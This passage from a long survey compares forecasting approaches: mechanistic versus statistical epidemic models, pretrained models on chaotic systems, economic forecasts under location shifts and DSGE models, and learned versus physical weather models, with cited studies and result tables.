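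The researchers made forecasts every 20 days, for 7 and 14 days ahead. Each of the 14 models was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst. The table shows some of the results. The rank is based on the weighted interval score and runs from 0 for always best to 1 for always worst. The percentage error leaves out each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

| Model | Rank, 7 days | Rank, 14 days | Percentage error, 14 days |
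|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.26 | 0.29 | 110% |
| ARIMA | 0.31 | 0.36 | 135% |
| Exponential curve | 0.55 | 0.54 | 39% |
| Mechanistic, both recovery rates estimated | 0.51 | 0.46 | 54% |
| Mechanistic, both recovery rates correct | 0.47 | 0.44 | 50% |
| Mechanistic, only the hospital rate correct | 0.36 | 0.35 | 47% |

Vector autoregression predicts several series together from their past values. It had the best average rank, but its occasional large misses gave it a high percentage error. It also used daily figures for new infections and people's movements, without noise or delay, which nobody has in a real epidemic. The exponential curve had the lowest percentage error, but its forecast ranges were sometimes far too wide, so it did badly on the interval score.

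Some of the mechanistic models used the simulator's true average recovery times, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 for severe ones, but this barely helped. The version with both true times had a slightly better interval score than the version that estimated both, but a worse rank on squared error. The best version used one true time and estimated the other. When a model's structure is wrong, an estimated value can partly compensate for what the equations leave out, and fixing it at the true value prevents this.

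The best model also depended on the stage of the epidemic. Vector autoregression was excellent while infections were growing quickly, but six other models beat it when transmission was low. A mechanistic model that used movement data did best when transmission had almost stopped.

Combining the forecasts worked better than picking one model. On the simulated epidemics, the median of all 14 forecasts had a better average rank on the interval score than any single model. Béchade and colleagues also tested the models on COVID-19 hospital data from five countries in 2020. For forecasts 14 days ahead, the median had a percentage error of 27%, compared with 38% for a rule that repeats the average of the past week. Only one of the 14 models beat that rule, a mechanistic model with an error of 31%.

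### Pretrained models on chaotic systems

Another way to avoid the fitting problem is to use a pretrained time-series model without fitting it to the new series. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) tested one such model, Chronos, on 135 simulated chaotic systems, with 20 starting points for each. Its training data contained about 100 billion observations, none from systems of this kind. For each series, Chronos received 512 points and forecast the next 300. Zhang and Gilpin compared it with several other networks they had trained separately on the same 512 points.

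The measure was how long each forecast stayed within a set percentage error. The three largest versions of Chronos did better than every separately trained network except NBEATS. In one example from the Lorenz system, the forecast stayed close to the real path for more than three Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7). But the same model could do much worse from a different starting point on the same system.

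Part of the explanation is familiar from Perretti and colleagues' method. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos often continues a series by copying a similar stretch from the data it has just received, which they call context parroting. Because the copied stretches come from the system itself, the forecasts can keep a realistic range and pattern even after they have diverged from the system's real path.

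None of the competitors had the true equations, so these results do not show that a pretrained model can forecast as well as the true one. The true model probably forecasts much better when the measurements are accurate. Someone who knew the exact Lorenz equations, and the current state to within 0.1% of its normal range, could forecast for nearly six Lyapunov times before the error reached 30% of that range.

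## What happens when the system changes: economic forecasting

A simulated population follows the same equation throughout, but new laws, technologies, wars and policies can move the level around which an economy's inflation or unemployment varies. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, the econometricians Clements and Hendry (2010) argue that unexpected shifts of this kind, called location shifts, are the main reason economic forecasts go badly wrong. After such a shift, a previously true model can forecast worse than a rule that uses no economics.

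Textbook theory assumed that the forecaster's model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure stays roughly the same. In an earlier paper, *Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Clements (2001) instead assumed that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly. Under these weaker assumptions, nobody can prove that including the real causes of an outcome improves a forecast of it.

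### A mean that moves from 0 to 4

Suppose that each period a series returns halfway to its mean μ, and a random shock with variance 1 then moves it again:

y(next) = μ + 0.5(y − μ) + shock

While μ is 0, the known true model forecasts half the latest value, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the shock. A cruder rule, "no change", forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one. It ignores the series' tendency to return to its mean, so its error includes half the latest value's distance from the mean as well as the shock. The series has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, so the crude rule's mean squared error is 1 + 0.25 × 1.33 = 1.33.

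Now suppose the mean moves to 4 and the forecaster doesn't know. The old model still forecasts half the latest value, when the right forecast is 2 plus half the latest value. Its forecasts are therefore too low by 2 on average every period, and its mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. Once the series has settled around 4, the mean squared error of the "no change" forecast is 1.33 again, because that forecast doesn't use the mean. In this kind of series, "no change" has a lower mean squared error than the old model after any shift larger than the series' standard deviation, which is 1.15 here. This threshold is the same however quickly the series returns to its mean.

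The example proves that a model that was exactly right before a shift can lose to a crude rule afterwards. The crude rule has not beaten the true model, because the old model is no longer true. A forecaster who knew about the shift would have a mean squared error of 1, as the optimality theorem requires. Clements and Hendry note that a "break" is partly a feature of the model. If an equation includes a term that switches on at the date of the shift, its parameters never change. But economists usually learn that date too late to put it in the equation.

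The "no change" rule does not predict the shift either. In the first period after the mean moves, its mean squared error is 5.33, slightly worse than the old model's. Hendry and Clements find that a break after the forecast harms the standard forecasting models equally, on average, and conclude that the risk of future shifts is no argument against causal models. The "no change" rule gains its advantage later, when the forecaster issues new forecasts and the old model's error recurs.

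### Which errors persist

Clements and Hendry classify seven sources of forecast error by whether the resulting errors average out to zero. Here are the seven, with illustrations from the same series.

| Source of error | Illustration | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean or trend | The mean moves from 0 to 4 | Not zero |
| Change in how the series responds to its past | It returns a fifth of the way to its mean each period instead of half | Often zero |
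| Past shift missing from the model | The forecaster estimated a single mean across an earlier shift | Not zero |
| Wrong dynamics | The next value depends on the last two values, but the model uses one | Often zero |
| Inaccurate data | The statistics office later revises the latest figure | Can be either |
| Estimated parameters | The forecaster estimates 0.5 as 0.45 | Usually near zero |
| Unpredictable shocks | The random shock each period | Zero |

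A shift in the mean can do much more damage than a change in how quickly the series returns to it. If the series began to return only a fifth of the way each period and its mean stayed at 0, the old model's mean squared error would rise from 1 to 1.25, compared with 5 after the shift in the mean. The forecaster might not notice the smaller rise, but a shift in the mean produces errors that keep the same sign, which soon attract attention. These figures depend on the sizes chosen for the two changes, so the claim that location shifts do the most damage is partly an empirical claim about economies. Hendry and Clements, who used a longer list of nine sources of forecast error, support it with simulations and past forecast failures as well as theory.

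Many economic models are especially vulnerable to changes in the system because they contain long-run relationships, such as a steady ratio of consumption to income. The equations pull each forecast back towards that ratio. If the ratio rises permanently, the model wrongly forecasts a fall towards its old level.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is differencing, or modelling changes in a series instead of its level, so that the mean drops out of the equation. The simplest version is to forecast no change. For a growing series such as GDP, the equivalent is to forecast the same growth as last period. Clements and Hendry explain that this crude method can work after a shift because the latest growth figure already reflects the shift, along with every influence the economist left out, and the forecaster has nothing to estimate. However, that figure also contains last period's random shock,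 which will not recur, and the forecast is always a period late.

Intercept correction keeps the old model but adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast, as the book chapter *Seeing into the Future* explains. In the example, the old model's errors average 2 after the shift, so adding the latest error removes the bias. But that error also includes a random shock, which raises the mean squared error to 2. (Differencing the old model's equation gives exactly the same forecasts here.) A forecaster can reduce the added noise by averaging several recent errors. The last remedy in the table is updating, in which the forecaster re-estimates the mean as new data arrive.

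The table gives mean squared errors for a shift that follows 50 quiet periods. All the methods except "no change" use the correct speed of return.

| Method | No shift | 1st period after | 3rd period | 5th period | 51st period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| No change | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Add the last error | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
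| Add the average of the last four errors | 1.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Re-estimate the mean from the whole record | 1.02 | 5.02 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 2.01 |
| Model that knows of the shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Re-estimating from the whole record adds almost nothing to the forecast loss when the mean is stable, but after a change the 50 old observations slow the estimate's adjustment for a very long time. Averaging four errors adds 0.25 to the loss per period when nothing has changed and reduces it by 3.75 per period once the average has adjusted. Ignoring the transition, averaging reduces the overall loss if the forecaster would otherwise be using an outdated mean in more than one period in sixteen.

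It would be better to correct the model only when there has been a shift, but the forecaster has to detect it. Hendry and Clements warn that someone who tests every period will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the chance of at least one in five years is 64%. In the example, the same test applied to the latest error would miss the real shift in its first period about half the time.

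A measurement error can also look like a shift. If the latest observation is too high by 1, that adds 0.5 to the old model's forecast, 1 to the "no change" forecast, and 1.5 to the forecast that includes the model's last error. In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle and Clements analyse measurement errors alongside real shifts, because a method that adapts quickly to shifts will also react to measurement errors.

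Hendry and Clements use this theory to explain why simple methods did well in the early forecasting competitions. Exponential smoothing, for example, adapts quickly to a new level. They think its simplicity is incidental, because a straight-line trend is just as simple but forecasts badly. They also cite a 1999 study of the Norwegian central bank's model. Crude extrapolations were more accurate than the model up to four quarters ahead, but less accurate at twelve quarters, where their extra noise outweighed their smaller bias. But in work by Stock and Watson that they also cite, "no change" forecasts did relatively poorly.

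### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a regularity in past data may depend on what people expected the government to do. When policy changes, expectations change too, and the regularity can disappear. So a model meant to stay accurate after a policy change has to describe things that policy does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

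Suppose that unemployment, in percent, always follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank has kept inflation close to 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find that the data fit "unemployment = 7 − inflation" perfectly. According to that line, raising inflation to 5% would cut unemployment to 2%. But if the central bank makes 5% its permanent policy, people come to expect 5%, the line's intercept rises from 7 to 10, and unemployment returns to 5%.

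This is a location shift that an economist with the right theory of expectations could have predicted. An intercept correction would repair the unemployment forecast only after the policy had failed. So Lucas's argument is much stronger for a central bank that wants to know in advance what a new policy will do than for someone forecasting next quarter's unemployment after the policy has taken effect. The theory also would not help predict a shift it leaves out, such as a pandemic.

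Hendry and Clements doubt that the critique matters much in practice, because they see no empirical evidence for it. They suggest that people may themselves use the kind of adaptive rule that wins forecasting competitions. If everyone in the example expects last year's inflation to continue, unemployment equals 5 minus the change in inflation. An economist could estimate that relationship from past data, and it would still hold after the move to 5%.

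### DSGE models against autoregressions

Lucas's critique helped to inspire dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models (McDonald and Shalizi, 2022, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*). These models start with households deciding how much to work and spend, and firms deciding how much to invest and how many people to hire. Everyone looks ahead, and the economist works out how the whole economy behaves if they all choose as well as they can. *Posterior Predictive Analysis for Evaluating DSGE Models* (Faust and Gupta, 2012) explains that people in the simplest versions react to news far faster than real people do. Economists therefore add "frictions", such as prices that firms can change only occasionally. The standard example, published by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters in 2007, uses seven kinds of random shock to explain seven series, including GDP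 growth, inflation and interest rates.

*Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) compared the Smets-Wouters DSGE model with statistical models on US data from 1992 to 2007. Each forecast used only the figures available at the time, and every model was refitted to the latest 20 years of data. For GDP growth, an autoregression was usually the most accurate one quarter ahead and the DSGE model two years ahead. For inflation it was the other way round. A forecast of no change did well for inflation two or more quarters ahead and for interest rates up to a year ahead, but not for GDP growth.

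Earlier studies had made DSGE models look better by comparing them with a weak benchmark, usually a vector autoregression of all seven series. That benchmark has 105 coefficients if it uses two past quarters, and even with Bayesian shrinkage it was less accurate than a vector autoregression of just three series. Gürkaynak and colleagues also found that the DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to those of the other models towards the end of the period. They suggest that hindsight may have helped its earlier forecasts, since Smets and Wouters had designed the model to fit data up to 2004. They end the test period before the 2008 financial crisis, arguing that a model without banks or housing could not have forecast it. That is reasonable for comparing models in normal times, but it leaves out the kind of change that Clements and Hendry worry about.

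Some of the disappointing record may be due to the period rather than the models. If a central bank offsets every movement in inflation that it can predict, only unpredictable movements remain, and even the true model can do no better than a constant forecast. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak gave this kind of explanation in 2010 for the forecasting record in the calm years before the crisis.

Structural error is another likely cause. Forneron and Qu (2026), in *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models*, tested the Smets-Wouters model against real data and rejected it for consumption, whose volatility and persistence it gets wrong. They also show how hard it can be to find the faulty equation. They simulated a small economy in which the central bank reacts to current inflation, then analysed the data with a model that was correct except that its central bank reacts to expected inflation.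 The mismatch appeared mainly in inflation and hardly at all in the interest rate, which the faulty equation sets. This weakens Jabot's argument that a model with explicit equations lets its user diagnose what went wrong.

### Refitting a model to its own output

The parameters could also be at fault, and McDonald and Shalizi tested this. They simulated data from the Smets-Wouters model, fitted the same model to those data and measured how well it predicted later simulated data. The model's structure was therefore correct, as it was when Hartig and Dormann refitted the logistic map. McDonald and Shalizi began with 25 years of simulated quarterly data and extended the record in steps to 275 years. They started each search for the best fit at the true parameter values, to make those values as easy as possible to find. They then compared the fitted model's errors with those of the true model.

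In a second test, they fitted the model to real data with the labels swapped, so that hours worked was labeled as inflation, for example. An ordinary vector autoregression fits equally well whatever the labels, because it treats all the series alike. But a model that captures how the economy works should fit mislabeled data much worse than correctly labeled data.

They reported that the model did badly on both tests, but those results are unreliable. In December 2022, Shalizi announced in *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* that bugs affect all the paper's numerical results, and no corrected version seems to have appeared. The economist Josh Brault had found one of the bugs, in a thread that the blog himaginary (2022) reprints. The code multiplied each random shock by its standard deviation twice. A shock that should have had a standard deviation of 0.45 had one of about 0.20, so the simulated economy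 varied far too little.

Shalizi still expects the general conclusion to hold, because an older and simpler DSGE model behaved the same way with different code. He accepts that readers may be less confident. The refitting test remains a good idea, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022) notes that other economists had run such tests before. Until someone repeats the test of the Smets-Wouters model with correct code, it is no evidence on whether economists could estimate that model if it were true.

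### The pandemic and the inflation after it

The pandemic tested DSGE models on an economy that had changed suddenly. Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, reviewed forecasts their model had produced since 2011. These are better evidence than most because the economists made them before they knew the outcomes. Until the pandemic, the model was about as accurate as the average professional forecaster on GDP growth and slightly worse on inflation. From late 2020 to mid-2023, typical errors at least doubled for both the model and the professionals, except in very short-range forecasts, and the model fell much further behind the professionals on inflation. The professionals usually had more recent data, which accounts for some of the gap.

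In spring 2020 the economists added temporary shocks to the model to represent the pandemic. By December 2021, the model attributed nearly all of the rise in inflation to cost increases. The effects of such increases had faded quickly in the past, so it forecast that inflation would soon fall, but inflation stayed high. In June 2022 the model forecast that economic activity would drop as interest rates rose, and that didn't happen either.

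Del Negro and colleagues did not compare the model with an autoregression, but other studies show how autoregressions performed in these years. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) uses interval scores, for which lower is better, to compare the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of inflation from 2020 to 2023 with those of an autoregression and a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR).

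| When the forecast was made | IMF | Autoregression | BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn of the same year | 0.72 | 2.24 | 2.36 |
| Spring of the same year | 5.26 | 4.32 | 4.28 |
| Autumn of the year before | 11.46 | 8.08 | 7.85 |
| Spring of the year before | 14.82 | 8.50 | 9.61 |

The IMF's forecasts were much better than the autoregression's in the autumn, when most of the year was over, but worse at every longer horizon. The autoregression's advantage may have come partly from its wider ranges, which missed the outcome less often.

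More elaborate statistical methods did not solve the problem. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), every model struggled to beat an autoregression from 2020 to 2022, even excluding forecasts made in the first months of the pandemic. Only two of the pretrained models, Moirai-large and Chronos, matched a standard Bayesian vector autoregression, and the pretrained models' training data included the pandemic. For monthly US inflation, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) found that "no change" forecasts did surprisingly well.

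In the broadest recent comparison, *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions*, Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel (2026) tested eleven DSGE models and two BVARs on the United States and the euro area. No model was best throughout. Simpler models did well at short range and in stable periods. In recessions, DSGE models with extra structure, such as a financial sector or a more detailed labour market, forecast better. Adding special shocks for the pandemic helped only temporarily. The recession results give some support to the case for structure, but to choose the right model in time, a forecaster would have to know that a recession had begun and which mechanism it involved.

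Smets and Wouters are among the economists who still defend the approach. Coenen, Mazelis and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation and monetary policy in medium-sized New Keynesian DSGE models*, report that adding energy prices and financial frictions improved the European Central Bank's DSGE forecasts. They consider the models particularly useful for working out what would have happened under a different policy. They also say the recent inflation exposed weaknesses, and call for more detail on supply.

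Economists disagree about how much a bad forecast should count against a model used for policy. Del Negro and colleagues see little reason to trust the other results of a model that forecasts poorly. Hendry and Clements argued in 2001 that a forecast failure shows only that something has changed, and that the change may not affect the policy advice. The answer seems to depend on what caused the failure. The ECB (2025) attributes about 70% of its error in forecasting inflation for late 2022 to unexpected energy and food prices. A model could correctly describe how the economy responds to energy prices and still forecast inflation badly because those prices were unexpected. The New York Fed's mistake about how long cost increases would keep inflation high is more serious, because a central bank needs to know that when it sets interest rates.

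## Physical equations against learned models: weather and planetary orbits

Meteorologists agree more than economists do about which equations describe their subject, because air obeys the same laws of motion and heat as any other fluid. For decades, the best weather forecasts came from computers that solved those equations. Neural networks that contain none of them now forecast better on most measures, which challenges the view that forecasters should seek the true structure.

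### How the two kinds of model work

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box change over a step of seconds or minutes. The central equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of air:

dv/dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω × v + g + F

Here v is the wind velocity, ρ the air's density, p the pressure, Ω the Earth's rotation, g gravity and F friction. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, and the Earth's rotation deflects it. Further equations track mass, heat and water.

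These laws are well tested, but a computer can only solve them approximately. The leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 kilometres wide. Many clouds and nearly all turbulence are smaller than that. Modellers therefore add parameterisations, approximate formulas that estimate the average effect of the clouds in a box from conditions such as its temperature and humidity. Selz and Craig describe these formulas as semi-empirical in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* So even the best physical model is misspecified, although most of its structure comes from well-tested laws.

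A learned model replaces all of this with one function. In the notation of Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, it is

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere, N is a neural network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Training adjusts the network's millions of parameters until its output matches what the weather did next, over about forty years of records. For a longer forecast, the computer feeds the output back in as the next input.

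Most learned models train on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by running a physical model through past decades and correcting it with observations. The model's equations supplied the values where nobody had measured the weather. ECMWF's learned system, AIFS, also starts each forecast from the physical system's estimate of the current weather. ECMWF found that the first version of the AIFS ensemble made worse forecasts when it started from the output of a new version of the physical system, so ECMWF had to upgrade both on the same day in May 2026. When AIFS outperforms the physical system, the comparison is therefore between a network plus a physical model and the physical model alone. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but they are at an early stage.

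### How they compare now

In 2023 Pangu-Weather became the first neural network to beat ECMWF's physical model, though only slightly, and Google's GraphCast soon followed. ECMWF ran both networks experimentally until May 2026. Since 2025 it has used its own learned model, AIFS, for official forecasts alongside its physical system, the IFS. AIFS and the IFS each have a single-forecast version and an ensemble version, which makes about fifty forecasts from slightly different starting states or with different random numbers.

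The main comparison comes from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. The table adds results for sunlight and wind from *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), for waves from *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), and for the upper atmosphere from ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. A gain of "a day" means a six-day learned forecast is about as accurate as a five-day physical one.

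| What is forecast | AIFS compared with the physical system |
|---|---|
| Most surface and upper-air variables, single and ensemble | Errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better in the medium range, a gain of half a day to a day |
| Sunlight at the ground and wind at 100 metres, single | A gain of about a day in the medium range |
| Wave height | Errors about 10% lower in the medium range, a gain of about a day |
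| Position of tropical cyclones | Much smaller errors |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Generally larger errors, because the forecast storms are too weak |
| Temperature about 16 kilometres up, ensemble | Less accurate |

ECMWF checked the ensemble's temperature forecasts near the ground against weather stations and found they were better at all lead times. The ensemble's rain forecasts were better for the first half of the fifteen days. These figures are mostly for the versions that ECMWF replaced in May 2026.

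*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts at weather stations and found that the physical ensemble forecast better than the learned model, AIFS, in all three regions of the world and at every lead time. Statistical correction, which forecasters usually apply before publishing, removed much of the difference. One day ahead, the corrected forecasts differed significantly at only a quarter of the stations, and the physical system was better at 71% of those. In the tropics, however, the corrected AIFS forecasts were better at every lead time.

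### Record-breaking weather

A network with good average scores could still fail in conditions absent from its training data, where a model built on physical laws ought to have the advantage. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this using weather over land in 2018 and 2020. They counted an observation as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

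In ordinary weather, GraphCast and a network called Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. But HRES beat GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time when the weather broke records. The networks forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks could not extrapolate and behaved as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

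But a network could show much of this pattern even if it extrapolates well. These networks train on squared error or something close to it, so their forecasts are close to averages over the possible outcomes, which are less extreme than a single physical run. Suppose the temperatures in a physical run vary as much as real ones and have a correlation of 0.9 with them. Multiplying each forecast departure from normal by 0.9 leaves the information in the forecast unchanged but lowers the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.19, in units of the variance. On days that turn out three standard deviations warmer than normal, however, the physical run averages 2.7 and the shrunken version 2.43, so the shrunken version misses by nearly twice as much. The gap grows in proportion to how extreme the day is. If temperatures are normally distributed, the shrunken version also forecasts departures above 2.5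 standard deviations only 44% as often as they occur.

Scoring forecasts only on records that happened also rewards a model for predicting too many records, because its false alarms are not counted. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the first author of the earlier study, examined this with forecasts for 2022. The table gives its results for heat records at lead times of one to ten days.

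| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES again did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that happened. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, Aurora usually did best, and HRES did worst at longer lead times. That score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, so it isn't neutral either. When they separated the information in the forecasts from errors that recalibration could fix, the models were roughly equal, with Pangu-Weather a little behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also recalibrated the forecasts before comparing them,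 and found GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES about most kinds of extreme.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both models forecast a record, and they plotted the trade-off between misses and false alarms. HRES did better on both tests. But in the main version of their study, they checked HRES against ECMWF's own analyses and the networks against ERA5, which may explain some of the difference from the later results.

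They also expected networks that forecast probabilities to have the same trouble with records, but this turned out to be wrong, at least for heat. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of Google's learned ensembles with the physical ensemble, both with and without a standard statistical correction to the physical ensemble, on forecasts for 2022 up to five days ahead.

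| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The physical ensemble's forecasts were too close together and, in particular, did not extend high enough. The correction fixed most of this problem without changing the equations, but the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores.

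The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analyses, which contained about 796,000 heat records for the year. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 appeared in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the physical ensemble won some of the comparisons. To resolve the disagreement, Wessel and colleagues used observations from 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records (lower is better) was 10% lower than the physical ensemble's at three days and 19% lower at three and a half days.

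This is strong evidence that learned ensembles forecast record heat better today, though it covers one year and one variable. It is weaker evidence that they can extrapolate, a question Wessel and colleagues leave open. A record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, so the training data may include many examples of similar air. If a network was trained on analyses from after 2017, its data may also include temperatures that broke the earlier record.

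### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test whether a network can extrapolate by removing the extremes from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with an earlier network, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) They deleted from the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or stronger and a quarter of the data. They then tested the network on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

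Networks trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, although they made them somewhat too weak. Networks trained without any strong cyclones rarely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. Networks trained without a random quarter of the weaker weather did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the problem. The usual checks would not have caught it, because all the networks were equally good at forecasting ordinary weather.

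The network did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. It could still forecast many Category 5 storms there, apparently by applying what it had learned from the other ocean. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because different physical processes drive them. Zhang and colleagues note that a similar transfer may explain how GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. So a network can forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data include the same kind of event elsewhere. This supports a narrower version of the ecologists' argument that mechanisms transfer better than correlations, namely that the mechanism matters most when the data contain no comparable event from any region.

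Newer networks forecast cyclones much better than earlier ones did. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 cyclones. For the 2025 season, Google's FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probability forecasts of a storm's position than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But FGN's peak winds were too weak for the first several days, while the physical ensemble's stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analyses on average. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system also trained on a cyclone database has overcome this weakness. Its intensity forecasts are better than those of HAFS, a physical model built for hurricanes, and its position forecasts have a lead-time advantage of more than a day over the best global models.

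This shows that learned models can forecast intensity, but it does not contradict the deletion experiment, because the newer systems were trained on records that include severe storms. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with one of them.

### The missing butterfly effect

A network can also be compared with the atmosphere by how fast small errors grow in each. Meteorologists believe that in the real atmosphere a tiny disturbance grows extremely fast inside storm clouds, spreads to larger scales, and ruins forecasts of the whole globe after about two weeks. They call this the butterfly effect, and it is stronger than the chaos of the logistic map. In the logistic map, each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting value added the same number of steps to the forecast, but in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement adds less time than the one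 before.

Selz and Craig ran weather models from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON, a physical model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where it was raining. None of six AI models reproduced this properly. Some showed no rapid growth. In others, the growth came from numerical noise spread over the whole map, and in two of these it disappeared when the model ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales in them, but that the rapid early growth is still missing.

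One of the six was NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the fluid equations in the usual way and uses a neural network only for processes inside the grid boxes, such as cloud formation and rain. Its designers trained the two parts together on forecasts of up to five days. The compromise is appealing because it keeps the well-tested laws and replaces only the doubtful formulas. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* lists NeuralGCM among the models that match or surpass physical ones. Yet its butterfly effect was also noise. Correct fluid equations were evidently not enough to produce a real one, and a coarse grid cannot be the whole reason, because ICON showed the effect even with boxes 80 kilometres wide, about the size of NeuralGCM's.

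The failure hardly matters for present forecasts. After two days, errors grew at a similar rate in every model, physical or learned. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect will dominate only once errors in the starting states fall to about a tenth of their current size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing butterfly effect is part of why the networks forecast so well. They experimented on Lorenz 96, a simulated system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The slow variables stand for large weather patterns and the fast ones for small-scale processes such as clouds. They gave one network only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, and another all the variables at every time step of the simulation. The second network reproduced the rapid growth of errors much better, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

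Their explanation is that a network with complete data has to forecast the fast variables too, and chaos quickly spreads its small errors in them to the slow variables. A network that never sees the fast variables learns only their average effect, like the regression that left out x₂ and was still correctly specified for how Y varies with x₁. The result is consistent with the proof that the known true model is unbeatable, because the network with complete data had learned only an approximation to the true equations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues scored single forecasts, and averaging many runs would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

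The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had error growth more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less controlled than the simulation, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so also has more chances to make errors.

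Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network to work out yesterday's weather from today's, and it stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Physical equations fail almost at once when a computer runs them backwards, because the backward run has to restore differences that friction and mixing smoothed out, and any small error grows rapidly. The network has evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. That seems to be an advantage for forecasting next week's weather, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect it to be a handicap in long climate simulations, where the missing processes matter more.

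### Planetary orbits

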